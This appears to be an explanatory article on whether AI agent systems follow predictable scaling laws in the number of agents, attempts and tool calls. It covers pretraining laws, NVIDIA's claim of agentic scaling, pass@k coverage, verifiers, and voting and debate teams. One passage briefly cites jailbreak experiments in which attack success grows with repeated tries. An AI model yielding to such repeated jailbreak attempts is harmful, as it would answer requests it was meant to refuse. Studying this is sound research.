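# Do AI agent systems follow a predictable scaling law in the number of agents and tool calls?

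## What a scaling law is, and what one for agents would have to predict

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts an outcome from the amount of some input, including amounts nobody has tried yet. The best-known scaling laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. They let a developer estimate how well a model will predict text before paying to train it. Developers now also spend heavily on running finished models as agents, which use software tools and work for long stretches, sometimes in large teams. It is much less clear whether any formula predicts the return on that spending.

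### Pretraining

The outcome in a pretraining law is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one.) Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They compared the loss with model size, amount of data and compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Each time they found a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For model size it reads

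L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. The exponent for compute is smaller still, about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by some 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Those are poor returns, but very steady ones. The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) hardly mattered.

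The steadiness comes with conditions. Each law holds only while the other inputs are plentiful: if the data stay fixed while the model grows, improvement tails off. Nor can the loss fall to zero, since some of any text is unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues expected their curves to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in their range. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the limit into the formula:

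L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens, D. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

The researchers then tested a prediction well outside the range of their experiments, which is a useful example for anyone hoping to find a law for agents. They had fitted their curves to more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. The curves implied that Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, was too big for its training budget, and that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, should do better for the same compute. This was a long extrapolation, since Gopher's budget was roughly 190 times the largest one in their series of fixed-budget experiments.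 They trained the smaller model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Their result also overturned earlier advice. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the training text 1.8 times longer, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply both by about 3.2. Both groups had smooth curves, but Hoffmann's group traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how a model's adjustments shrink during training. The earlier team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they had to. This one untuned setting skewed the whole law, and the harness around an agent, which has many more settings, could easily do the same.

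*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data behind the corrected fit and questioned that fit too, both its constants and their confidence intervals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model" because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. The pretraining laws are therefore a high but imperfect standard.

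These laws also predict only loss, which does not directly measure usefulness. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. They had to test the model to get this score, because their formula has no term for exam scores.

With agents this gap becomes the main problem, since the people who use them care whether the program works or the proof is correct. Success is harder to measure precisely than loss. Kaplan and colleagues set aside about 660 million tokens for testing, enough to detect small differences in loss. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 50% will often score anywhere from 40% to 60% by luck, so an improvement of a few points is hard to distinguish from chance. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so any curve that fits them has to level off,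 and buyers of compute usually most want to know where that happens.

### More of what?

An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and continues. A tool call is one action outside the model's own text, such as searching the web or running code. NVIDIA gives a very small example in a post about its Vera processor. The model writes a command to compile and run a short program. An ordinary processor executes the command and returns the output, "Hello, world!", with a note that the task succeeded. The model uses this to choose its next action. A serious coding job may repeat that cycle hundreds of times.

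The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory, prompts and stopping rules. Two or more agents working on one task make a team, whether or not they communicate. Some teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task among subagents and combines their results.

"Scaling agents" could therefore mean adding agents, letting each one take more steps and make more tool calls, or letting it think longer before each step. All three use more tokens, so total tokens could also be the input. The outcome could be accuracy (the share of tasks on which the final answer is right), coverage (the share that at least one attempt solves), the best score any agent on the team reaches, the time taken, or the length of task an agent can finish.

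A researcher can plot any of these inputs against any of these outcomes, and the choice makes a large difference. Imagine 100 programming problems. A certain agent always solves 20 of them, never solves another 20, and has one chance in ten on each of the remaining 60. Teams of different sizes now try all 100, with every agent working alone and all of them at the same time. The system cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so for each problem it hands in one agent's answer at random. On average, the results would be:

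| Agents | Problems that at least one agent solves | Problems on which the submitted answer is right | Tokens per problem in the second column (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 1 |
| 4 | 41 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 69 | 26 | 6 |
| 64 | 80 | 26 | 21 |

These curves all come from the same runs, in which coverage triples but accuracy does not change. Elapsed time barely changes because the agents work in parallel, but each problem in the second column becomes far more expensive.

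The example also shows how extrapolating from smaller teams can mislead. A team of 64 agents solves 80 problems, and no larger team will solve more, because this agent can't solve the other 20 however often it tries. Coverage rises by 28 problems between 4 and 16 agents. Extending that step as a log-linear trend, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the output, would give a forecast of 97 problems for 64 agents.

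### NVIDIA's fourth law

The most prominent claim that agents have a scaling law comes from NVIDIA, the leading AI chipmaker. In November 2025, the company listed three scaling laws on its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), for pretraining, post-training and inference. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. Inference means running the model, and its law, which NVIDIA usually calls test-time scaling, is that a model reasons better if it can write more tokens before answering. By March 2026, the company had added agentic scaling, which Computer Weekly's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin platform, details Groq integration* (2026) reported as the "fourth scaling law" and one of the main themes of NVIDIA's annual conference.

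In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, NVIDIA's chief executive says that an agent does research, uses tools and, most importantly, starts subagents, so one worker becomes a large team. He compares this with running a company, where hiring more employees is much easier than scaling himself. "And so the next scaling law is the agentic scaling law," he says. "It's kind of like multiplying AI." He adds that what the agents learn then flows back into training, and that across the whole cycle "intelligence is gonna scale by one thing, and that's compute."

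The comparison has some force, since large companies build things that no individual could. But hiring is also the classic case in which the tenth person adds less than the second, and Huang gave no formula for how much the tenth agent adds. Earlier in the same interview, he explained Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of parallel computing. Under this law, making half of a job a million times faster only makes the whole job about twice as fast. He was talking about chips and networks, but the same arithmetic applies to agents. If half of a project has to be done one step after another, adding any number of agents to the other half will at best halve the total time.

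It is also unclear which input the law is about. In the interview, Huang talks about multiplying the number of agents. In NVIDIA's post on the Vera processor, the input is the number of actions, as models "take more steps, call more tools, run more evaluations". StorageReview, a trade publication, summarized the conference keynote's version as AI systems communicating with other agents and so increasing demand for computing. One could test any of these claims, but a result that confirmed one might not be evidence for or against the others.

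The outcome is even less clearly defined. *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, Kari Briski's explainer of the three earlier laws for NVIDIA, defines scaling laws as descriptions of how performance improves as data, parameters or computing resources increase. Most of the company's figures about agents cover only the resources. In the keynote transcript (NVIDIA, 2026), Huang estimated that over two years the computing needed for AI work had grown 10,000-fold and usage perhaps 100-fold, which together make a millionfold rise in demand. At another event that month, according to Morgan Stanley's summary, *Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that agentic AI can use a million times more tokens than a standard prompt. Even if it can, whether those tokens are worth their cost depends on what the agents get done.

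NVIDIA's measurements are of hardware performance. The Vera post reports over 1.8 times the performance of competing processors at running agents' code in sandboxes, which are isolated environments for executing programs safely. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* uses real coding sessions by agents and reports 30 times the throughput per megawatt and a 35-fold lower cost per token for the company's newest system. Cheaper tokens let users run more agents for the same money. But faster chips also speed up failed attempts, so evidence for a scaling law would have to include how often the sessions ended in working code and how that rate changed as the number of agents grew.

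NVIDIA has a financial interest in the answer. NVIDIA (2026) reported that data centers brought in $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue for the quarter ending July 26, 2026. In another post, NVIDIA says the three earlier laws "explain the demand for GPUs", the chips it sells. That comes close to using "scaling law" to mean a reason customers will keep buying. The claim could still be true, and NVIDIA was plainly right that agents would use a great deal of computing, but the evidence for the law has to come from sources other than NVIDIA.

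### Four tests

The history of pretraining suggests four tests for that evidence. A relation between agents and results counts as a scaling law to the extent that it passes them.

1. **A stable formula.** One curve, with a stated input and a stated outcome, should fit the data, and it should keep its form when someone repeats the runs or makes a reasonable change to the harness. Three or four team sizes are rarely enough, because a power law, a log-linear trend and a curve that is about to go flat can all pass close to the same few points.

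2. **Successful prediction beyond the fitted range.** Somebody should use the small runs to forecast a much larger one, and then carry out the larger one. Chinchilla is the model for this. A curve drawn through results that are already in, however neatly it fits, is a description of those results.

3. **Parameters that carry over to new tasks and models.** When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text they had not trained on, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but otherwise improved in step. They also warned that constants such as N_c depend on how one cuts text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. It would be unfair to ask more of agents than that. A law for agents may need a new constant for each benchmark, provided that a few cheap runs are enough to find it. If the exponent changes with every task and every new model, the formula cannot help anyone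 plan.

4. **Full accounting of cost.** The input has to include everything that the result required: failed and discarded attempts, the orchestrator's tokens, the checking of answers, the computers that run the tools, and any human help along the way. Even a complete count of tokens can mislead. In estimating compute, Kaplan and colleagues could leave out a term that grows with the amount of text the model has in view, because their models saw only 1,024 tokens at a time. According to NVIDIA, an agent's session can build up to hundreds of thousands of input tokens. At that length the missing term may no longer be small, and a token late in a long run can cost considerably more than one at the start.

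## Repeated independent attempts at the same problem

The simplest way to add agents is to run k copies of one agent on the same problem without letting them communicate. The copies need no orchestrator and can all run at once. Because they are independent, elementary probability predicts much about the result. Researchers usually measure coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems that at least one of the k attempts solves. This setup is the most likely to follow a scaling law, if any agent system does.

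### The 2024 experiments

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Monkeys* that such a law exists. They gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH) and competitive programming (CodeContests). A fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real issues from GitHub projects. On these, the model worked as an agent with tools for searching and editing code. Each attempt was a whole session, and the expense limited the researchers to 250 attempts per issue.

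Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. Some very weak models gained even more, with Pythia-160M going from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed one GSM8K problem 10,000 times because the answer key was wrong.

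The researchers fitted this curve:

c ≈ exp(a k^b)

Here c is coverage, and a and b are fitted constants, both negative. The negative logarithm of coverage therefore follows a power law in k. When coverage is high, this logarithm nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failures by a fixed factor. The curve fit most models and tasks well, but it fit poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Lean proofs, and Brown and colleagues called their laws less exact than training scaling laws. They also found that models from the same family had curves of nearly the same shape on a given task, so raising coverage from 20% to 40%, for example, took about the same multiple of attempts for a small model as for a large one.

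### Newer models and longer tasks

Those models are now old, and four of the five tasks asked for a single answer without tools. More recently, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents, though with far fewer attempts, running three models 32 times on each of 100 command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a strong model with downloadable weights, solved 72.8% of the tasks with one attempt and 92.0% with 32. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough for a consumer device, went from 42.0% to 85.0%. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for this kind of work, led it by 13 points with one attempt but trailed it by one point with 32. On these tasks, the extra training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable at things it could already do. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, Tmax-9B still led by almost six points with 32 attempts.

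Frontier models also differ in consistency. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 250 software security repairs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts at 138 tasks and on one to three attempts at another 44, for a coverage of 72.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent, with 132 and 66 tasks, but its coverage was 79.2%, although the two models' single-attempt scores were within three points of each other. Repeated attempts increase coverage only when an agent's results vary, so a ranking at k = 1 can reverse by k = 4.

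Inconsistent agents are a problem when every attempt has lasting consequences. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of its attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once (its coverage), but only 10.9% of them all 20 times. The test software restored the company's records before each attempt. A real company can discard a bad draft of a program, but a mistaken refund has already been paid by the time a later attempt succeeds, so coverage on tasks like these greatly overstates the value of extra copies.

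### Where the power law comes from

Suppose an agent has probability p of solving a particular problem on any one attempt. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the failure rate falls exponentially, because each additional attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. With p = 0.2, it drops below 1% after 21 attempts. A power law falls far more slowly, which makes the power-law curves reported in 2024 puzzling. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and confirmed that the failure rate on each individual problem falls exponentially. The power law appears only in the average over problems, and only when enough of them have a very small p.

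An example with just two kinds of problem shows how averaging changes the curve. Let half the problems have p = 0.2 and the other half p = 0.001:

| Attempts (k) | Coverage where p = 0.2 | Coverage where p = 0.001 | Coverage of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 1% | 45% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

Progress is rapid at first, nearly stops once the easier half of the problems is solved, and picks up again when k reaches the hundreds. Extending the log-linear trend from the first ten attempts would forecast 80% for 100 attempts and an impossible 115% for 1,000. Extending the trend between 10 and 100 attempts instead gives 64% for 1,000, which is 17 points too low.

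Real benchmarks have many levels of difficulty, and the bumps can merge into a smooth curve. After k attempts, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those whose chance p of being solved in a single attempt is below about 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), and the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this and, under mild conditions, the converse, that a power law in the average failure rate implies a density of that form. When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). When b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the average failure rate.

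This explanation also accounts for an exception. In experiments on jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse), the success rate against most models followed a power law in the number of tries, but against Llama 3 8B it rose faster. Every prompt in the test had eventually worked on that model, so there was no long tail of very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) includes a proof that, in general, failures die out faster than under any power law when very small values of p are rare enough.

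The exponent therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of difficulties as well as the model. Removing the hardest problems would change the exponent even with the same agent. A new model would change it too, because each model has its own p for every problem. This is a weakness compared with pretraining laws, whose trend carried over to new kinds of text. The general form of the curve may carry over to a new task, but a forecaster has to measure the exponent again, and the similarity of curves within model families saves only some of that work.

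### Forecasting from a few attempts

A coverage forecast depends on how the success rate p varies across problems, especially near zero, and not only on its average. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage at ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A small sample contains very little information about success rates this close to zero.

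With n attempts at each problem, one can estimate coverage without bias for any k up to n by calculating how often a random k of the n attempts would include a success. Forecasting coverage beyond n requires an assumption, usually that the logarithm of coverage is linear in the logarithm of k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared such forecasts with the results of 10,000 actual attempts per problem. Lines fitted to at most about 100 attempts per problem forecast poorly and sometimes predicted coverage above 100%. The fitted points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent evidence, and a trend that dominates at small k can give way to a slower one at larger k.

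Their own method assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It fits that distribution to the raw counts of successes and devotes more of the attempts to the hardest problems. For k up to 1,000, its forecasts were more accurate than those of the straight line and of an earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which tended to underestimate coverage. This is the closest thing here to the Chinchilla test, although the researchers checked their forecasts against existing attempts. They could not test forecasts for k in the millions, because 10,000 attempts cannot measure a p much below one in 10,000.

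The data can't establish how far to trust the beta assumption. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem generally leave coverage beyond n attempts undetermined, however many problems there are. Coverage at k depends on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^k, because these powers appear when (1 − p)^k is multiplied out. Making n attempts at each problem provides estimates of only the first n averages. Adding problems makes those estimates more precise but doesn't provide the missing averages.

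If p = 0.001, 16 attempts all fail 98.4% of the time, and if p = 0.0001, they all fail 99.8% of the time. Those rates are hard to tell apart, but 1,000 attempts would solve the problem 63% of the time if p is 0.001 and less than 10% if it is 0.0001. Using four sets of results from the 2024 experiments, Singh and Singh found that 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate at k = 1,000 uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. Where failures are rare, even a large factor may amount to only a few percentage points of coverage. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty for MATH shrank to about 3%. The beta forecast was still wrong on GSM8K, where one problem's p of 0.0013 was far from the rest. By one way of counting, the forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85.

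### Picking out the right attempt

Coverage gives credit for correct answers that nobody may be able to identify. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the accuracy of the whole system as a product:

accuracy = coverage × conversion

Conversion is the chance that the system submits a correct attempt when at least one of its attempts is correct. It depends on the verifier, which is whatever tells right answers from wrong ones.

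A proof checker such as Lean is the ideal verifier because it accepts only valid proofs. Any coverage on its problems therefore turns directly into accuracy, which makes formal mathematics the most favorable case for very large runs. Ordinary mathematics problems have no such tool. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried picking an answer by majority vote and with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Even with the method that gained the most from the extra attempts, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, since a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will lose a majority vote.

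Agents leave more evidence behind than a bare answer does, such as error messages and test output. Even so, models often fail to recognize success in it. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and had different models pick the one most likely to be right:

| Benchmark | Random choice | Qwen3.5-9B picks | GLM-5.2 picks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite (the 100 command-line tasks) | 42.0% | 54.2% | 64.6% | 85.0% |
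| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.6% | 35.8% | 44.0% | 56.2% |

On TBLite, most of the benefit came within about eight attempts. The judges here only read the record of each attempt, and might have done better if they could have run their own tests. But Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found a similar problem on a mixture of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Going from one attempt to four raised coverage by about half, while the accuracy of the answers models chose lagged behind and in some cases fell.

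Purpose-built verifiers help, but by very different amounts. *SWE-World* (2026) describes one that predicts how a proposed bug fix would fare in testing. On SWE-bench Verified, using it to choose among eight attempts raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%, compared with about 59.5% for two older verifiers. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), choosing among 32 attempts on the same benchmark improved a 32-billion-parameter model by only 4.5%. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports gains of 1.1 to 2.4 points from choosing among three attempts on three versions of SWE-bench. But on some web-research questions, the same procedure achieved about 70% of the gain that perfect selection would have produced.

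A test suite is better than a judge that only reads, because it runs the code, but some wrong programs still pass. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the effect. Suppose the tests accept a fraction t of correct attempts and a fraction f of wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted attempts at random. Any one attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). The chance of submitting a correct answer after k attempts is then

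(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The part in brackets is the chance that the tests accept at least one attempt, and it soon gets close to 1 as k grows. The ratio a/s is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. It does not depend on k, so more attempts cannot raise accuracy above it.

If we check the programs in the earlier example with tests that accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones, accuracy has a ceiling of 83% on the problems with p = 0.2. On those with p = 0.001, the ceiling is only 2%, because wrong programs that pass outnumber correct ones by about fifty to one. An imperfect verifier is therefore almost useless on the problems that only a very large team can solve. Accuracy over the whole set is 39% with ten attempts and 43% with either 100 or 1,000, although coverage rises from 45% with ten attempts to 82% with 1,000.

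Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling with real programs. They used the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much more thorough tests to judge correctness. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests, and many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited compute. When they subtracted a penalty for each wrong program submitted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The ceiling does make accuracy easier to forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar's method, which estimates the terms of the formula from a small trial, predicted results at large k better than an extended power law, though it had no advantage in predicting coverage alone.

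Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had known correct solutions that failed the tests, and that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. Their headline figure of 56% on SWE-bench Lite also relied on the benchmark's own grading tests to identify successful attempts. Developers seldom have such a test for a newly reported bug.

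Checking also costs money, and small details of the harness can outweigh the effect of extra attempts. Yang and colleagues had five models each write three programs for each of 100 programming tasks. Submitting the program that passed the most of the examples printed with the task gave 453 correct submissions out of 500. Having the same model read all three programs and choose one gave 376 and cost more. Much of that shortfall arose because the system submitted nothing when the model returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases recovered 61 correct answers at no extra cost.

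Making many attempts with a cheap model can be cheaper than making one with a better model, but it is not always. In the 2024 experiments, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. That comparison counted an issue as solved if any attempt solved it, which assumes that a correct attempt can always be identified at no cost. Yang and colleagues scored only the submitted answers and included the cost of judging. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with three attempts and a judge scored 86.7% at 17.6 cents per problem, while a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.0% at 10.3 cents.

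## Teams that vote or debate

A team without a verifier has to settle on an answer by itself. The simplest way is a vote, in which the most common answer wins. In a debate, the agents also read one another's answers and revise their own before voting. Researchers score only the final answer, so these experiments measure accuracy rather than coverage. Early results suggested that accuracy keeps rising as a team grows. More recent work has found that extra agents mostly repeat each other's mistakes, and one pair of researchers has proposed a formula for how much extra agents add.

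### The early claims

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, asked a model the same question up to 40 times and submitted the most common answer. For programs, which seldom match exactly, they submitted the one that most resembled the rest. Each "agent" was a single query to the model, with no tools. The table gives accuracy with one query and with 40:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Chess positions | MMLU | HumanEval (short programs) |
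|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 35% → 59% | 3% → 9% | 14% → 18% | 42% → 51% | 14% → 18% |
| Llama2-70B | 54% → 74% | 5% → 11% | 12% → 13% | 55% → 60% | 24% → 33% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73% → 85% | 29% → 39% | 51% → 55% | 59% → 70% | 67% → 73% |

Voting helped in every case tested, sometimes a lot. On GSM8K, Llama2-13B with about 15 votes matched a single answer from Llama2-70B, a model five times its size. Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote of a "scaling law", in quotation marks, but fitted no formula to their curves. On an artificial arithmetic task with adjustable difficulty, the gain from voting grew with difficulty at first, then shrank once the task was largely beyond the model.

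Later work has found little reason to use many more agents. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) repeated the method with at most 25 agents, because the variance had settled well before that in a preliminary test. *EMS* (2026), which describes a more efficient way to run votes, reports that expanding the pool from 9 agents to 13 increased token use by 29.9% and accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 1.52%.

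*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a "collaborative scaling law" for networks of more than a thousand agents, all running on GPT-3.5. An actor at each node produces a version of a piece of work, and a critic on each connection tells the next actor how to improve it. Only the work is passed on, without the conversation behind it, so the text that any one agent must read grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes instead of the square of that number.

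The researchers tried chains, trees and denser networks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 nodes. Quality, an average of scores on four benchmarks, rose slowly, then quickly, and then leveled off. They described it with a logistic curve:

quality = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ

Here n is the number of nodes, and the four Greek letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each shape of network.

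The reported number of agents depends on whether critics are counted. A fully connected network of 64 actors has 2,016 connections, each with its own critic, so nearly all the agents are critics. Most network shapes stopped improving at about a hundred agents, which in a fully connected network means only about 14 actors. The evidence for the curve is thin, because the researchers fitted four constants to seven network sizes and did not use the curve to predict results for a size they had not yet run.

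It is also hard to say what improved. Going from 1 node to 16 made the output 7.5 times longer, and Qian and colleagues note that longer work does better on scores that reward meeting many requirements. On HumanEval, where a program either passes its tests or fails, all six network shapes scored between 37% and 55% at about four nodes, below the 61% of a single model reasoning step by step. The network's shape also made a large difference, with MMLU accuracy at that size ranging from 28% to 69%. In the network's favor, majority voting with the same number of model calls gained only 0.9% and stopped improving at about eight agents.

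Larger networks can also fail outright. *AgentsNet* (2025) is a benchmark where agents pass messages through a network to complete tasks such as agreeing on a leader. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell steadily as the network grew from 20 agents to 100, where it was close to zero. But each added agent also makes the problem bigger, so the result doesn't show how extra agents would affect performance on a problem of fixed size.

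### When more votes lower accuracy

When agents independently answer a question with two possible answers, each with probability p of being right, the majority vote of a large team is almost always right if p is above one half and almost always wrong if p is below it. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* that accuracy on a benchmark containing both kinds of question can therefore rise and then fall as the number of calls to the model increases.

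As an example, suppose a benchmark has 60 easier questions with p = 0.8 and 40 harder ones with p = 0.4:

| Agents voting | Accuracy where p = 0.8 | Accuracy where p = 0.4 | Accuracy on all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 68% |
| 7 | 97% | 29% | 70% |
| 25 | 100% | 15% | 66% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 61% |

The best team has seven members. At that size, the vote is nearly always right on the easier questions, but adding members keeps making it worse on the harder ones, and a very large team is right only 60% of the time, less often than a single agent. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, so the outcome depends on whether it is the model's most common answer. *PACE* (2026) proves that if it is, the chance of a wrong vote shrinks at least exponentially as votes are added, at a rate that depends on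 the square of the correct answer's lead. Large teams therefore help mainly on questions where the model is close to undecided.

Chen and colleagues' model of easy and difficult questions also predicted the accuracy of voting systems well, and they needed only a small number of test questions to estimate the best number of calls. The effect of adding agents to a vote is thus fairly predictable, although the prediction may be that accuracy will fall.

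Voting can also fail for more mundane reasons. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested a web-browsing agent that proposes several actions at each step and takes the most popular one. With 20 proposals per step instead of one, its success rate on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark fell from 22.6% to 15.1%. The researchers suspect that votes for the same action were split because the model had worded it in several ways.

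### Effective team size

Agents built on the same model have the same knowledge and tendencies, so their errors often coincide. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for correlated samples, which calculates how many independent observations would be equally informative.

Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's score and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two agents' scores, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are always the same. The average score of N agents then has variance

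(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Independent agents would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N_eff equals N when the correlation ρ is 0, but if ρ is fixed above 0, N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many agents are added. At a correlation of 0.1, a million agents are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

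Agents' scores can be correlated even if the agents never communicate. In the example with 100 questions, the agents vote independently on each question, but their scores across the whole set have a correlation of 1/6 because they all do better on the easier questions. The effective team size, N_eff, therefore can't exceed 6. It is 3.5 for the team of 7 and 5.7 for the team of 101, although the larger team is less accurate. N_eff measures how much independent information goes into the vote, and more such information makes the result worse on questions where the model tends to choose the wrong answer.

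### The Ringelmann law

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, turned this correction into a scaling law by letting the correlation depend on team size:

ρ = c N^(−β)

N_eff = N / (1 + c (N − 1) N^(−β))

The name comes from Maximilien Ringelmann, who published measurements in 1913 showing that people pulling on a rope each contributed less as the group grew. The exponent β determines how N_eff grows in large teams. If β is 0, the correlation is constant and N_eff levels off at 1/c, which the researchers call a hard ceiling. If β is between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps rising, but sublinearly, in proportion to N^β. With β = 0.25, doubling N_eff takes 16 times as many agents. If β is 1 or more, N_eff grows in proportion to N, but none of the researchers' fits gave a β close to 1.

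Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in teams of up to 30. Each agent answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice. In a debate, it saw everyone else's latest answers before revising. Two control conditions kept the same prompt but changed what the agent saw. For self-correction, it was the agent's own previous answer, presented as if a colleague had written it. For noise, it was answers to unrelated questions. These are the results on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,017 word problems with numerical answers:

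| Before revising, each agent sees | c | β | Effective size of a 30-agent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other agents' answers (debate) | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Its own previous answer (self-correction) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.1 |
| Answers to unrelated questions (noise) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6.4 |

If β is exactly 0 for debate, then by the formula 30 agents are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.57), or about 1.7 independent ones. A thousand or even a million agents would be worth about 1.75.

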